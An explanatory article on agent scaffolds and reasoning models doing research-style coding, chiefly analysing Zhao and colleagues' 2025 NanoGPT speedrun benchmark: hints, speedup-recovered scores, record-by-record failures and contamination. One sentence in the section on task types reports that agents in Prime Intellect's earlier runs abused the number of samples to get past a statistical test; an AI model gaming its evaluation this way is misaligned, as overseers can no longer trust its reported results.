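# Agent scaffolds on research-style coding tasks: where they help reasoning language models and where they stall

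## What is an agent scaffold, and what is a research-style coding task?

An agent scaffold is the program around a language model that lets the model edit code, run it, read the result and try again. A language model on its own only produces text, so the scaffold opens files, starts training runs, detects crashes and returns the results to the model as text. An *agent* is one model running in one scaffold, so the same model in two scaffolds counts as two agents and may well get different scores.

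Research-style coding tasks are programming jobs that resemble the daily work of machine-learning researchers, such as implementing a published method from its description or making a model train faster. Researchers give these tasks to agents largely to find out how much AI could speed up AI research. Scores measure the whole agent, and much of the difficulty in interpreting them is separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

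Most of the models in these experiments are *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. How long they work is often a setting in the scaffold. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) found effort levels from "minimal" to "ultra" in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and an adjustable thinking budget in Anthropic's Claude Code. A label such as "xhigh" next to a model's name in a results table gives the effort setting.

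### One turn of a scaffold

Suppose the task is to speed up a script that trains a small language model, and the agent has a hint to store the network's intermediate values in a shorter number format. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, built a scaffold for tasks like this one. It first assembles a prompt from the task description and the hint. The model works out an edit, and an open-source tool called Aider applies it to the script. The scaffold then runs the new version on a machine with eight GPUs. The run produces a log with losses and timings, or an error message if it crashed. In a separate call, the model summarizes the log, and the scaffold saves the script, its measurements and the summary together as one candidate program.

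The scaffold uses a fixed rule to pick which program to change next. In the fullest version of the rule, it tries to repair a crashed program about half the time, up to a maximum number of attempts, and otherwise asks for an improvement to the fastest program so far. A scaffold that keeps a set of candidates and picks among them by a fixed rule is a *search scaffold*. The types of step it can take, such as drafting, debugging or improving a program, are its *operators*.

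A *coding harness* lets the model choose each next action. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes the loop of one such system, SuperCoder. The model's reply may contain tool calls, which are requests to read a file, edit it, search the code or run a shell command. The harness carries them out, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool calls or when it reaches a limit on turns or time. According to *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), Claude Code and Codex share the same broad design. The loop does not keep track of candidates or the best script so far, so the model can return to an earlier version only if it chooses to and has kept a copy.

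The difference affects how people count effort. Each step of Zhao and colleagues' search scaffold ends in one run of one candidate, so two agents with equal budgets get the same number of attempts. A model in a coding harness may read code for an hour, write a plotting tool and then start several runs in a row. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 experiment, the AI company Prime Intellect gave each agent a code repository, a rulebook and one message telling it never to stop. Some runs lasted eight days.

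Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and called what drives the loop arguably the most fundamental distinction among them. In nine of the 13, the model picks its own tools throughout. The distinction is less sharp in practice than in the definitions, though. For example, Moatless Tools, one of the 13, can be configured to run the same single-step agent either in a plain loop or inside a tree search that scores each branch.

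### The parts

Barbaste and colleagues use "harness" and "scaffold" almost interchangeably, though they slightly prefer "harness" for a finished product. An "evaluation harness", by contrast, is a program that runs a whole agent against a set of test tasks.

Researchers divide agent scaffolds into parts in different ways. Rombaut describes three layers: the control loop, the tools and environment, and the management of context, memory and models. Barbaste and colleagues, who studied eleven systems including Claude Code, count seven subsystems because they treat safety controls, sub-agents and extensions separately. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, lists six parts. All three schemes include a loop, a set of tools and some handling of context and memory.

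The research baseline mini-SWE-agent implements a whole scaffold in about 100 lines of Python: a loop, a prompt template, one tool, a list of messages and two limits. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of Rust. Barbaste and colleagues attribute most of the code in large systems to safety, user interfaces and extensibility, which have little to do with finishing the task.

Rombaut counted anywhere from zero to 37 tools per scaffold, but every scaffold that lets the model choose its actions offers some way to read, search, edit and execute code. In mini-SWE-agent, a single shell tool does all four.

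A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and days of training logs from a long experiment will not fit. In mini-SWE-agent, the history grows until the program crashes. Seven of the eleven systems in Barbaste and colleagues' study ask a model to summarise the older conversation once it passes a threshold, then continue from the summary. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, does this at half the model's limit and keeps the latest 30 percent of the history word for word. A summary can lose an important number, so some scaffolds also keep memory in files. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a log file used this way during two weeks of agent runs. After a summary had replaced the old conversation, a fresh copy of the lead agent could read the log and continue the work.

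Neither source-code study measured performance. Rombaut ran no benchmarks, arguing that published scores come from different models and that the model confounds such comparisons more than scaffold design does. Barbaste and colleagues excluded benchmark scores from their comparison for much the same reason. They note that mini-SWE-agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. Because those scores come from different models, they are weak evidence about the scaffolds at best. Measuring what one part of a scaffold contributes requires keeping the model the same and changing only that part.

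### Three kinds of task

Zhao and colleagues sort their tasks by whether the agent gets a hint. In a *reproduction task*, the hint describes an improvement that people have already made, and the agent must rebuild it from that description. In an *optimization task*, the agent starts from the same script but gets no hint, and must make the script faster by any method it can find.

Failure on a reproduction task is informative because the problem is known to be solvable and the attempt can be compared with the human code. Success is less informative. It shows that the agent can turn a description into working code, which Zhao and colleagues call "a necessary (but not sufficient) skill" for autonomous research, but someone else had already come up with the idea and found that it was worthwhile. The model may also have seen the solution, or its ideas, in its training data, which researchers call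 *contamination*.

In an optimization task, the agent has to decide what to try, tell which changes help, and know when to abandon an approach, so a good result is better evidence of research ability than a successful reproduction. It is still weak evidence of originality, because small adjustments from the literature can earn the same score as a new method. Failure is also harder to interpret than in reproduction, since no improvement may have been possible within the budget. Agents may game the score, too. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, models abused the number of samples to get past the statistical test, and the company tightened its rules in response.

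Open-ended research has no score or target. The agent would have to choose the question, design an experiment that could answer it and judge whether the answer matters. Only this kind of work could show that an agent does research in the full sense, but it is the hardest to grade because experts have to read the output and may disagree about it. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2025 that systems attempting the whole process, from hypothesis to written report, often failed to run experiments that matched their stated goals.

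### The NanoGPT speedrun

Much of the evidence on reproduction and optimization comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the contest uses a version with 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) took its target loss of 3.28 from a replication of GPT-2 by the programmer Andrej Karpathy, which reached that loss after 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs.

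*Validation loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The contest averages this over about 10.5 million tokens. A loss of 3.28 means that the geometric average of *p* is e^(−3.28), or roughly 1 in 27.

A few more terms are easiest to learn from the contest's own records:

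- The *optimizer* is the rule that turns the model's errors at each training step into changes to its parameters. A new optimizer called Muon cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024.
- *Attention* is the part of the network through which each token draws on the tokens before it. A faster implementation, working over much longer stretches of text, brought 7.2 minutes down to 5.03.
- The *learning-rate schedule* sets how large the parameter changes are as training goes on. One record in January 2025 came partly from letting the rate fall to 0.1 instead of to zero.
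- *Numerical precision* is the number of bits the computer spends on each number; fewer bits mean faster but rougher arithmetic. Moving intermediate values to a 16-bit format saved 0.4 minutes.
- A *seed* is the number that determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters. A different seed gives a slightly different final loss, and this variation is *seed noise*.

The contest has several tracks, and the agent experiments have mostly used two of them.

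| | Wall-clock track | Optimizer track |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Time to reach 3.28 on eight H100s | Number of training steps to reach 3.28 |
| What contestants may change | Almost anything, apart from the training and validation text and some compiler settings | Optimizer, schedules, initialization and some hyperparameters |
| What stays the same | Text, hardware, target | Text, model architecture, target |

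A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate. Another track uses a 350-million-parameter model, with a target of 2.92. Results on the wall-clock and optimizer tracks are not interchangeable. Faster arithmetic shortens each step, which helps on the wall-clock track but not on the optimizer track, which counts steps. An optimizer that learns more per step but takes twice as long per step could win on the optimizer track and lose on the wall-clock track.

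Seed noise matters here because an agent that tries hundreds of variants and keeps the best single run will eventually keep a lucky one. Jordan's rules for the wall-clock track require enough runs to show, at a significance level of *p* < 0.01, that the mean loss is 3.28 or lower. On the optimizer track, Prime Intellect required eight runs on seeds that the agent could not touch, with a mean below 3.27859, a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Even the same code on the same seed gives slightly different losses because GPUs do not repeat their arithmetic exactly, but this variation is much smaller than seed noise.

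The contest's public record makes it very useful for testing agents. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 wall-clock records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Each record came with its code changes and a description, so any two consecutive records make a ready-made reproduction task. Zhao and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark from 19 such pairs. Most of the gain came from ideas that already existed. By METR's classification, techniques imported directly from papers or libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted techniques for a further 3-fold, and contestants' own inventions for another 1.6-fold.

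METR also cautions that the records include only the attempts that worked, that pretraining is just one part of AI research, and that a trick that helps a model of 124 million parameters may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. The evidence on scaling is mixed. Muon has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2, and Jordan reports that a scaled-up version of the speedrun code trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to GPT-2's level 2.5 times more cheaply than Karpathy's baseline. But Jordan also expects that some of the contest's tricks won't scale.

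Contamination is harder to deal with. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that many of the changes that took the record from about three minutes to 2:20 in 2025 initially appeared only in the contest's repository, but the repository is public and a later model may have trained on it. METR's partial remedy is to start an agent from the latest record, so that there is no later record for it to have memorized. This works for optimization tasks, but a reproduction task needs an answer that already exists, so it is uncontaminated only while the record is newer than the model's training data. Even then, the idea behind the record may come from an older paper.

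## How much of a known speedup could agents rebuild in 2025?

In June 2025, Zhao and colleagues at Meta and the University of Edinburgh tested whether agents using four reasoning models could reproduce known speedups. In their Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark, an agent starts with one record-holding script from the NanoGPT speedrun and must match the next record, with or without a hint about what the human contestants changed. The best agent recovered a little under half of the human time saving on average with hints, and no agent averaged more than a fifth without them.

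The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models superseded all four long ago, so these scores from early 2025 are a poor guide to current agents.

### From records to tasks

By May 2025 the contest had 21 records, or 20 consecutive pairs. Zhao and colleagues left out the seventh record, whose whole gain came from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the scripts use. That leaves 19 tasks, including one that goes from the sixth record's script to the eighth's. Some of the target changes are tiny (one record came from lowering a single cap from 30 to 15), while others introduce a new optimizer or a new way of computing attention.

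The team ran each human record's code three times on its own cluster, the same hardware it used for the agents' code. The resulting times closely matched those on the contest's page.

The agent starts with the older script and a prompt that states the contest's goal and lists some restrictions. The script must still launch with the same command on eight GPUs, read the same training and validation files and print the same log lines, and it can't use any new packages. Later prompts add summaries of recent changes that failed. Each agent gets 20 attempts, each ending in a training run of at most an hour.

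The model is instructed to return only finished code when it gets a hint, but to write a plan first when it doesn't. Differences between hinted and unhinted runs may therefore reflect both the hint and the planning instruction, although the hint almost certainly matters more.

The team ran every combination of 19 tasks, six hint settings, five search variants (different rules for choosing which program to change next) and four models, with three seeds each, for a total of 19 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 6,840 agent runs. Runs took about ten hours on average on eight GPUs, or roughly 547,000 GPU-hours in all. The paper's total is a tenth of that and seems to be based on one hour per run.

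### The hints and how the team made them

DeepSeek-R1 drafted all the hints from the human code. The researchers then checked the drafts and edited them where they saw a need. There are three formats:

- *Pseudocode* is an outline of the change in a loose mixture of code and English. R1 wrote it from the differences between the two scripts and the contest's change log, with instructions to stick to the high-level logic and avoid implementation details.
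- The *text description* explains in prose what changed, why it helped and what technical difficulties it solved. For this one R1 saw both scripts in full.
- The *mini-paper* presents the change as a short scientific paper. R1 received everything above, including the other two hints, and had to write so that a competent engineer could implement the change.

The six hint settings are no hint, each format alone, pseudocode with text, and all three together.

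The hints for the first task vary widely in quality. The task was to cut training time from 45 to 31.4 minutes, a gain that came mainly from a better learning rate and *rotary embeddings*, which encode each token's position by rotating the network's internal vectors. The pseudocode sketches the rotation in a few lines and lists the other changes. The text description adds exact values, such as the new learning rate of 0.0018, but it also describes the rise from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold and gives the new batch size as 64 tokens, next to a total of 524,000. The mini-paper has a results section with losses for a model of 355 million parameters. R1's prompt template had no slot for experimental results, so R1 may well have made those numbers up. Human checkers evidently missed some errors, which may be part of the reason when agents do badly with the longer hints.

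### The score

The *fraction of speedup recovered* (FSR) is the share of the human time saving that the agent's code achieves:

FSR = (*t*_old − *t*_agent) / (*t*_old − *t*_new)

Here *t*_old is the training time that the agent's starting record takes to reach the target loss, *t*_new is the time the next human record takes to reach it, and *t*_agent is the time the agent's own script takes.

Record 11 took 7.2 minutes and record 12 took 5.03, so the human change saved 2.17 minutes. An agent whose script takes 6.33 minutes has saved 0.87 minutes, so its score is 0.87 / 2.17 = 0.40, or 40 percent. An agent that leaves the script unchanged scores 0, one that matches the human record scores 1, and one that beats it scores more than 1. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of the 19 task scores.

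The average gives every task the same weight, so it does not measure overall progress from 45 minutes to 2.93 minutes. Humans saved 13.6 minutes on the first task and about 3.5 seconds on the last. A script that happens to run one second faster therefore scores about 0.001 higher on the first task and 0.28 higher on the last. Each task also starts from human code, however badly the agent did on the previous one. When Zhao and colleagues made an agent build on its own earlier scripts instead, its score fell quickly.

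A score of 1 stands for the finished human record, so 40 percent measures how close the agents came to that record. The benchmark has no score for an engineer given the same hint and 20 attempts, so comparing the agents with human skill would need another experiment.

### Results by hint and by model

The table gives the FSR in percent for the five hinted settings. Each cell shows the mean over the five search variants, with the lowest and highest values in parentheses.

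| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 41 (40–43) | 13 (7–20) | 19 (13–23) | 13 (5–18) |
| Text | 20 (16–26) | 7 (6–10) | 16 (9–19) | 9 (3–14) |
| Mini-paper | 16 (12–25) | 13 (9–20) | 18 (15–24) | 18 (6–34) |
| Pseudocode + text | 33 (27–38) | 24 (20–28) | 19 (12–24) | 16 (9–30) |
| All three | 36 (24–46) | 34 (24–41) | 20 (14–26) | 23 (10–31) |

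o3-mini with pseudocode recovered about 40 percent under every search variant, which makes this the steadiest of the good results. The highest single score, 46 percent, came from o3-mini with all three hints in the variant called multi-AIDE, which can both repair crashed programs and branch out from working ones. DeepSeek-R1 came close to that with all three hints but did badly with any one of them. The hint format mattered much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

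The averages without hints combine very uneven results across tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' charts of individual tasks, o3-mini without a hint recovered between 99 and 102 percent of the first speedup in all five search variants, and between 63 and 67 percent of the second. On the other 16 charted tasks, it averaged only about 6 percent under multi-AIDE. The human code was still close to a plain baseline in the first two tasks, so ordinary tuning may have been enough. With pseudocode, o3-mini scored between 52 and 71 percent on the first task, well below its result without help. A hint leads the model to implement several changes at once, when it could otherwise try the easy ones first.

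The same charts cover only 18 of the 19 tasks, and their scores are much lower than the headline numbers. For o3-mini under multi-AIDE, the 18 scores average 29 percent with pseudocode and 27 percent with all three hints, against 43 and 46 percent in the paper's main results. Both sets of figures can be right only if o3-mini scored about 300 percent on the missing task with pseudocode and about 390 percent with all three hints. This is possible, since the human saving on that task was only 3.5 seconds, so a script about 14 seconds faster than its starting point would score 390 percent. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss the gap. If this is the explanation, one task supplies more than a third of the best result in the benchmark, and without it three hints no longer score higher than pseudocode. O3-mini may then have typically rebuilt a bit over a quarter of the known speedup, rather than nearly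 half.

### Why more explanation hurt one model and helped another

Adding a text description, or a text description and a mini-paper, to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's score in nine of ten comparisons. In the other, the score rose three points to 46 percent, with a standard deviation of four points across seeds. For DeepSeek-R1, the same combinations beat their best individual hint in nine of ten comparisons and tied in the tenth. The gain was 31 points under one search variant.

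Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini makes poorer use of long prompts, while R1's reasoning benefits from them. The results for o3-mini support the first part of this. It averaged 41 percent with the pseudocode but 16 percent with the mini-paper. R1 was told to include the pseudocode in the mini-paper, so the mini-paper should have contained most of the same information. The drop is therefore more likely to come from the material around the pseudocode than from missing information.

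But the longer hints also contain mistakes, claimed benefits and background that a programmer doesn't need, and a model that follows instructions closely could fail some attempts because of a wrong number. The experiment changed length and content together, so it can't separate their effects. Testing padded pseudocode or carefully corrected mini-papers could separate them.

R1's pattern is harder to explain. According to Zhao and colleagues, it generally scored lower with a single hint than with no hint, probably because it attempted complicated changes and produced code that crashed. An agent that changes nothing still has a working script. With several hints, R1 may have used one description to fill gaps in another. R1 had also written the drafts of the hints, so their style may have suited it, but that should have helped with single hints too.

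### The mean and the interquartile mean

Zhao and colleagues also report the *interquartile mean*, the average of the scores left after removing the lowest and highest quarters. Researchers use it when they have few runs per setting, because a single outlier has little effect on it.

The mean and the interquartile mean differ when a model fails on most tasks but occasionally does very well. Suppose one agent scores 0 on six tasks and 0.8 on two, and another scores 0.2 on all eight. Both have a mean of 0.2. The interquartile mean is 0 for the first agent and 0.2 for the second, because it excludes the top quarter of scores, which contains both of the first agent's successes.

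Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were erratic. It produced far more crashing programs than the other three models, and the share of crashes grew as the search went on, until broken programs outnumbered working ones. But some of its working programs were much faster than the starting script. Its interquartile mean was near zero, below DeepSeek-R1's, though its ordinary mean was higher.

Zhao and colleagues go further and describe Claude's ordinary mean as comparable to o3-mini's. Their detailed results do not support this for the hinted runs, where Claude trailed o3-mini in 23 of 25 combinations of hint and search variant. Averaged over all 25, o3-mini recovered 29 percent, R1 and Gemini about 18 percent each, and Claude 16 percent. Claude therefore trails R1 on both averages, though only slightly on the ordinary mean.

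Gemini 2.5 Pro crashed less than the others, but its interquartile mean was also near zero because its working code often failed to deliver the speedup described in the hint. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to produce robust code rather than implement the faster method correctly. Claude's occasional successes are useful to someone who can do many runs and keep the fastest script, but the interquartile mean is a better guide to a single unattended run.

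### Did the agents rebuild the human change?

An agent could get a good FSR by finding some other way to save time, so Zhao and colleagues also measured how closely its code resembled the human code. One measure uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a program so that similar programs get similar lists. The measure asks how much of the distance between the old human script and the new one the agent's script has covered:

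distance recovered = 1 − (distance from agent's script to new record) / (distance from old record to new record)

An exact copy of the new record scores 1 and an unchanged script scores 0. For the other measure, DeepSeek-R1 read the human and agent changes, listed the human ones that affect speed, and estimated what fraction of those the agent had implemented correctly.

Scripts closer to the human solution tended to be faster, and this tendency was stronger when the agent had richer hints. However, embedding distance accounted for only 0 to 27 percent of the variation in FSR, depending on the model and hint setting. The judge's scores correlated more clearly with FSR, but the judge was also one of the models tested and had drafted the hints. FSR is therefore best read as a measure of speed gained, and only as a rough measure of how faithfully the agent reproduced the human solution.

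### Had the models seen the answers?

Some of the record scripts are older than the models, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen them during training. They reply that neither R1 nor o3-mini accurately reproduced the speedups anyway.

That reply supports the main conclusion well enough. Contamination normally raises scores, so agents that failed when they may have seen the answers would be unlikely to do better if they hadn't. But the reply does not show how much of the partial success came from memory. If o3-mini recovered 40 percent of a speedup, some of that could be recall and some could be work based on the hint, and FSR counts both the same way.

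For R1 and o3-mini, training dates give a further argument against contamination. In discussing a different problem, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the two models' training data ended before the August 2024 release of FlexAttention, a PyTorch module used in the twelfth record. In their conference slides, they go further and describe the module as outside the models' knowledge. If the data did end before that release, it can't include Muon's record, which dates from October 2024, or any later one, so 18 of the 19 target scripts would be uncontaminated. Even without seeing the scripts, the models could still know some of the ideas in them, such as rotary embeddings, which had been in the literature for years.

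Scores also fell on later records. The models may have memorized only the older ones, but later records were also harder to improve on, and the two explanations are difficult to separate with one score per task. Zhao and colleagues do not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their reply. Both scored below o3-mini in most settings, so whatever they had memorized did not help them much.

High scores from newer models may partly reflect recall of known solutions. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 compared four models on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 40.7, against 18.6 for GPT-5.4 and 15.8 for Meta's own Muse Spark. When Meta's staff read the transcripts, the two leading models seemed to recall winning solutions in some of the competitions. It is unknown how much of their lead came from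 recall. A 2026 model that scored 95 percent on the speedrun tasks would raise the same suspicion, which could no longer be dismissed on the grounds that the model failed anyway. Zhao and colleagues expected that separating memory from skill would become more necessary as scores rose.

### No rerun with newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of this benchmark with 2026 models. Meta's scorecard for Muse Spark also omits the benchmark, although most of its authors worked at Meta. Cost may partly explain the lack of a full rerun, but testing one model with one hint setting and one search variant would take only 57 runs.

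The closest newer tests measure different things. NanoGPT-Bench, which appeared in May 2026 and is listed in *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026), measures how much of five months of human speedrun progress a coding agent can recover on a fixed computing budget. Claude Opus 4.6 led with 9.3 percent. This score is not comparable with the 46 percent from 2025, because it covers the accumulated progress of many records, while the older score is an average over single steps, each starting from a fresh human script and with a description of the answer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from August 2026, covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 newer models, but on the optimizer track, where FSR does not apply.

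There is some indirect evidence that agents have improved. The last record in the benchmark is 2.93 minutes (176 seconds). *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that cut a later record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations, without a finished human solution to rebuild. It made the GPU code load memory more efficiently and skip needless recomputation. The gain was less than half of the smallest human saving in the 2025 tasks, and METR calls AI agents' contributions to the contest so far relatively shallow. These agents were also built specifically for research and optimization and had human co-contributors, so their results are weak evidence of how a newer model would do in Zhao and colleagues' scaffold.

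A rerun could use newer tasks. METR counts 77 records up to March 2026, 56 of them set after the last one in the benchmark, and the newest are too recent for some models to have memorized. Four of those records credit an AI agent, so a few of the reference solutions would not be purely human.

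## Which code changes did they fail to rebuild, and why?

The success of agents in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark varied widely across the speedrun records. With a pseudocode hint, o3-mini recovered 81 percent of the time saved by a shorter number format, but only 4 percent of that saved by a new attention method. Most failures came in the second half of the contest, where telling the agent what to change often made little difference.

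### Results record by record

The paper's text numbers each record by its place in the contest, but its charts label each task by the record the agent starts from. So FlexAttention is record 12 in the text but number 11 in the charts, and the bar labelled 12 shows the change that led to record 13.

The table below numbers each task by the record that the agent had to match. Each score is the percentage of the human speedup that o3-mini recovered, averaged over the five search variants, from Zhao and colleagues' charts. Record 7 has no task, and the charts leave out record 21, which reduced the batch size.

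| Record | Main change | Kind | No hint | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Learning rate, rotary embeddings | Embeddings | 101 | 63 |
| 3 | Muon | Optimizer | 65 | 44 |
| 4 | Improvements to Muon | Optimizer | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Squared ReLU, padding, two stability changes | Architecture | 1 | 51 |
| 6 | Muon's work divided among GPUs | Parallelization | 0 | 48 |
| 8 | Separate input and output embeddings | Architecture | 5 | 60 |
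| 9 | Skip connections, momentum warmup, logit cap | Architecture | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 16-bit intermediate values | Numerical precision | 1 | 81 |
| 11 | U-net skip connections, doubled learning rate | Architecture | 2 | 71 |
| 12 | FlexAttention | Attention | 6 | 4 |
| 13 | Growing attention window | Attention | 13 | 31 |
| 14 | Value embeddings | Embeddings | 6 | 1 |
| 15 | Value embeddings in a U-net pattern | Embeddings | 2 | 5 |
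| 16 | Split value embeddings, sliding window | Embeddings | 12 | 18 |
| 17 | Fewer value embeddings, one attention layer removed | Embeddings | 8 | 15 |
| 18 | Logit cap lowered from 30 to 15 | Hyperparameters | 12 | 17 |
| 19 | 8-bit output layer, slower learning-rate decay | Numerical precision | 10 | 7 |
| 20 | Merged attention weights and four other changes | Attention | 3 | 8 |

Pseudocode raised o3-mini's average from 1 to 44 percent over records 4 to 11, but only from 8 to 12 percent over records 12 to 20. On the earlier records, the agent mostly lacked the idea and could often implement it once given it, while on the later records it still failed when given the idea.

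### Changes that a hint made possible

Record 5 is a typical architecture change. The human contestants squared the output of ReLU, a function between the network's layers that turns negative numbers into zero. They also padded the embedding table to a size that GPUs handle faster, initialized some layers to zero, and normalized two of the inputs to attention. Without a hint, o3-mini recovered almost none of this speedup, but with pseudocode it recovered half.

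Parallelization gave a similar result. Muon adjusts the proposed update for each weight matrix so that it acts about equally strongly in every direction, which requires several extra matrix multiplications. Record 6 divided this work among the eight GPUs instead of having each one repeat all of it. The agent never found this change by itself, but it recovered 48 percent of the saving when given pseudocode.

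The best result was for numerical precision. Given both pseudocode and a text description, o3-mini beat the human time for record 10 in four of the five search variants and averaged 118 percent. The change needs few edits and uses bfloat16, a well-established 16-bit format, so the model probably only had to learn where to apply the format.

As on the first task, o3-mini did better on the Muon task without a hint than with one, recovering 65 percent of the speedup. It very probably did not reinvent Muon. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached about 65 percent without a hint in some search variants, so the three models may well have found the same simple change to the training settings. The score for this task therefore can't be used to measure how well agents rebuild an optimizer.

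Record 4, a set of improvements to Muon, scores zero in every complete chart, whatever the model, hint or search variant. The change may have been too hard for all of them, but such a uniform result could also indicate a problem with the task, such as a starting script that behaves differently on the team's cluster. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss it.

### Changes that stayed out of reach

The kind of change predicted difficulty poorly. Records 10 and 19 both involve numerical precision, but o3-mini recovered 81 percent of the speedup from Record 10 and 7 percent of the speedup from Record 19. Part of Record 19's speedup came from computing the output layer in 8 bits. This is more delicate than moving to 16 bits, because large values overflow and small ones disappear unless the program rescales them. Record 19 also included two other changes.

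Embedding changes split in the same way. An embedding table holds a list of numbers for each token, which the network uses as its input. Record 14 added more tables whose entries feed directly into attention, the part of the network that carries information from one token to another. With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered 1 percent of the record's saving, less than it did with no hint, but R1 recovered 53 percent in one search variant when it had all three hints.

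Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing complexity of the changes. This is probably right for record 20, which combined five changes, but it doesn't fit record 18, where the contestants changed one number. They halved the limit that a soft cap places on the *logits*, the network's raw scores for each possible next token. This saved about ten seconds, and o3-mini recovered only 17 percent of that even with pseudocode.

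One possible reason is that a lower cap helps the model learn more per step but does not make the steps faster, so it saves time only if the script also trains for fewer steps. An agent that copies the new cap but keeps the old number of steps saves little time, and one that cuts too many steps misses the target loss. Later records also saved less time, so a small error in the number of steps could cancel most of the gain.

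Some failures may come from the hint rather than the agent. Record 9 combined skip connections, which carry values past several layers, with a gradual increase in the optimizer's momentum and the first logit cap. o3-mini scored zero in all five search variants when given only pseudocode, but recovered 38 percent under multi-AIDE when given all three hints. The pseudocode leaves out implementation details by design, and the agent may have needed some of them.

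These results are for models from early 2025. By May 2026, Prime Intellect found that newer agents on the optimizer track were very good at optimizer search, hyperparameter sweeps and combining methods, so newer agents are probably no longer weak at tuning.

### FlexAttention

Record 12 brought one of the largest relative gains in the contest's later history. No agent recovered more than 10 percent of that gain in any complete chart. When given pseudocode, o3-mini scored between 3.3 and 3.9 percent in all five search variants.

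The older script cut the training text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, and each token could attend to every earlier token in its block, about 512 on average. The new script uses sequences of about 64,000 tokens. If each token could still attend to everything before it, the average would rise to about 32,000, and attention would take 64 times as much compute per token. The script avoids this by letting each token attend only to a recent stretch of its own document.

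FlexAttention makes such limits efficient. The programmer writes a small function that specifies which pairs of tokens may interact, and PyTorch turns it into GPU code that skips whole blocks of forbidden pairs. Ordinary attention code with a mask typically computes many of those pairs and then discards the results.

This change requires the agent to edit several parts of the code. The data loader has to supply one long sequence instead of many short ones. The model has to find the document boundaries, build the mask and pass it to every attention layer. The validation code has to feed in text in the same form, and the batch size and learning-rate schedule may need adjusting. A mistake in any of these can crash the run, slow it down or raise the loss, and the agent gets no credit for the parts it got right.

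Zhao and colleagues suspected that R1 and o3-mini did badly because their training data ended before the FlexAttention module came out. To test this, they added text from a blog post about the module, including usage examples, to the prompts. They then averaged the scores over all hint settings and search variants.

| Fraction of speedup recovered | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without documentation | 0.10 ± 0.01 | 0.09 ± 0.01 |
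| With documentation | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.07 ± 0.01 |

The documentation made both models slightly worse. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that the agents failed only because nobody had shown them how to call the module. Unfamiliarity may still have hurt them, though. A model trained on thousands of programs that use the module might have done much better than one that had only read a blog post about it.

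The test also doesn't rule out an effect of prompt length. O3-mini usually did worse when the team added more text to the pseudocode, so the blog post's length alone may have hurt it. An equally long but irrelevant text would have been a useful control. It would also help to know how many attempts used FlexAttention, since an agent given the documentation may abandon a safe, small improvement for an ambitious change that crashes.

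The baseline also has an unexplained mismatch. The charts for this record, averaged over the same hints and variants, show about 4 percent for o3-mini, while the documentation test shows 10 percent without the blog post. Because these two reports of the same condition differ by about six points, a four-point difference between conditions is hard to trust fully.

Zhao and colleagues note in their conference slides that records 12 to 14 all use FlexAttention, so an agent trying to match record 13 starts from a script in which the module already works. The human change in record 13 let the attention window grow during training. O3-mini recovered 31 percent of the resulting saving with pseudocode and 13 percent with no hint, so it could evidently modify code around an unfamiliar module to some extent. Adding the module to a script that wasn't built for it was probably harder, although the two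 changes differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

### Building on its own code

In Zhao and colleagues' cumulative test, o3-mini started from record 1 and had to build each new record on its own previous script. It had all three hints and used multi-AIDE.

The agent recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup, about 20 percent of the second and none of the third. When it started from human code instead of its own, it recovered 60 percent of the second. From this comparison, Zhao and colleagues conclude that performance drops significantly when the agent depends on its own work.

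The drop is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the 60 percent comes from a chart of runs with the text hint alone. With all three hints and multi-AIDE, as in the cumulative test, o3-mini recovered 33 percent of the second speedup when it started from human code. A fall from 33 to 20 percent, with three seeds, is fairly weak evidence that errors build up. The zero at the third step doesn't strengthen that evidence, because that step is record 4, where agents starting from human code also scored zero.

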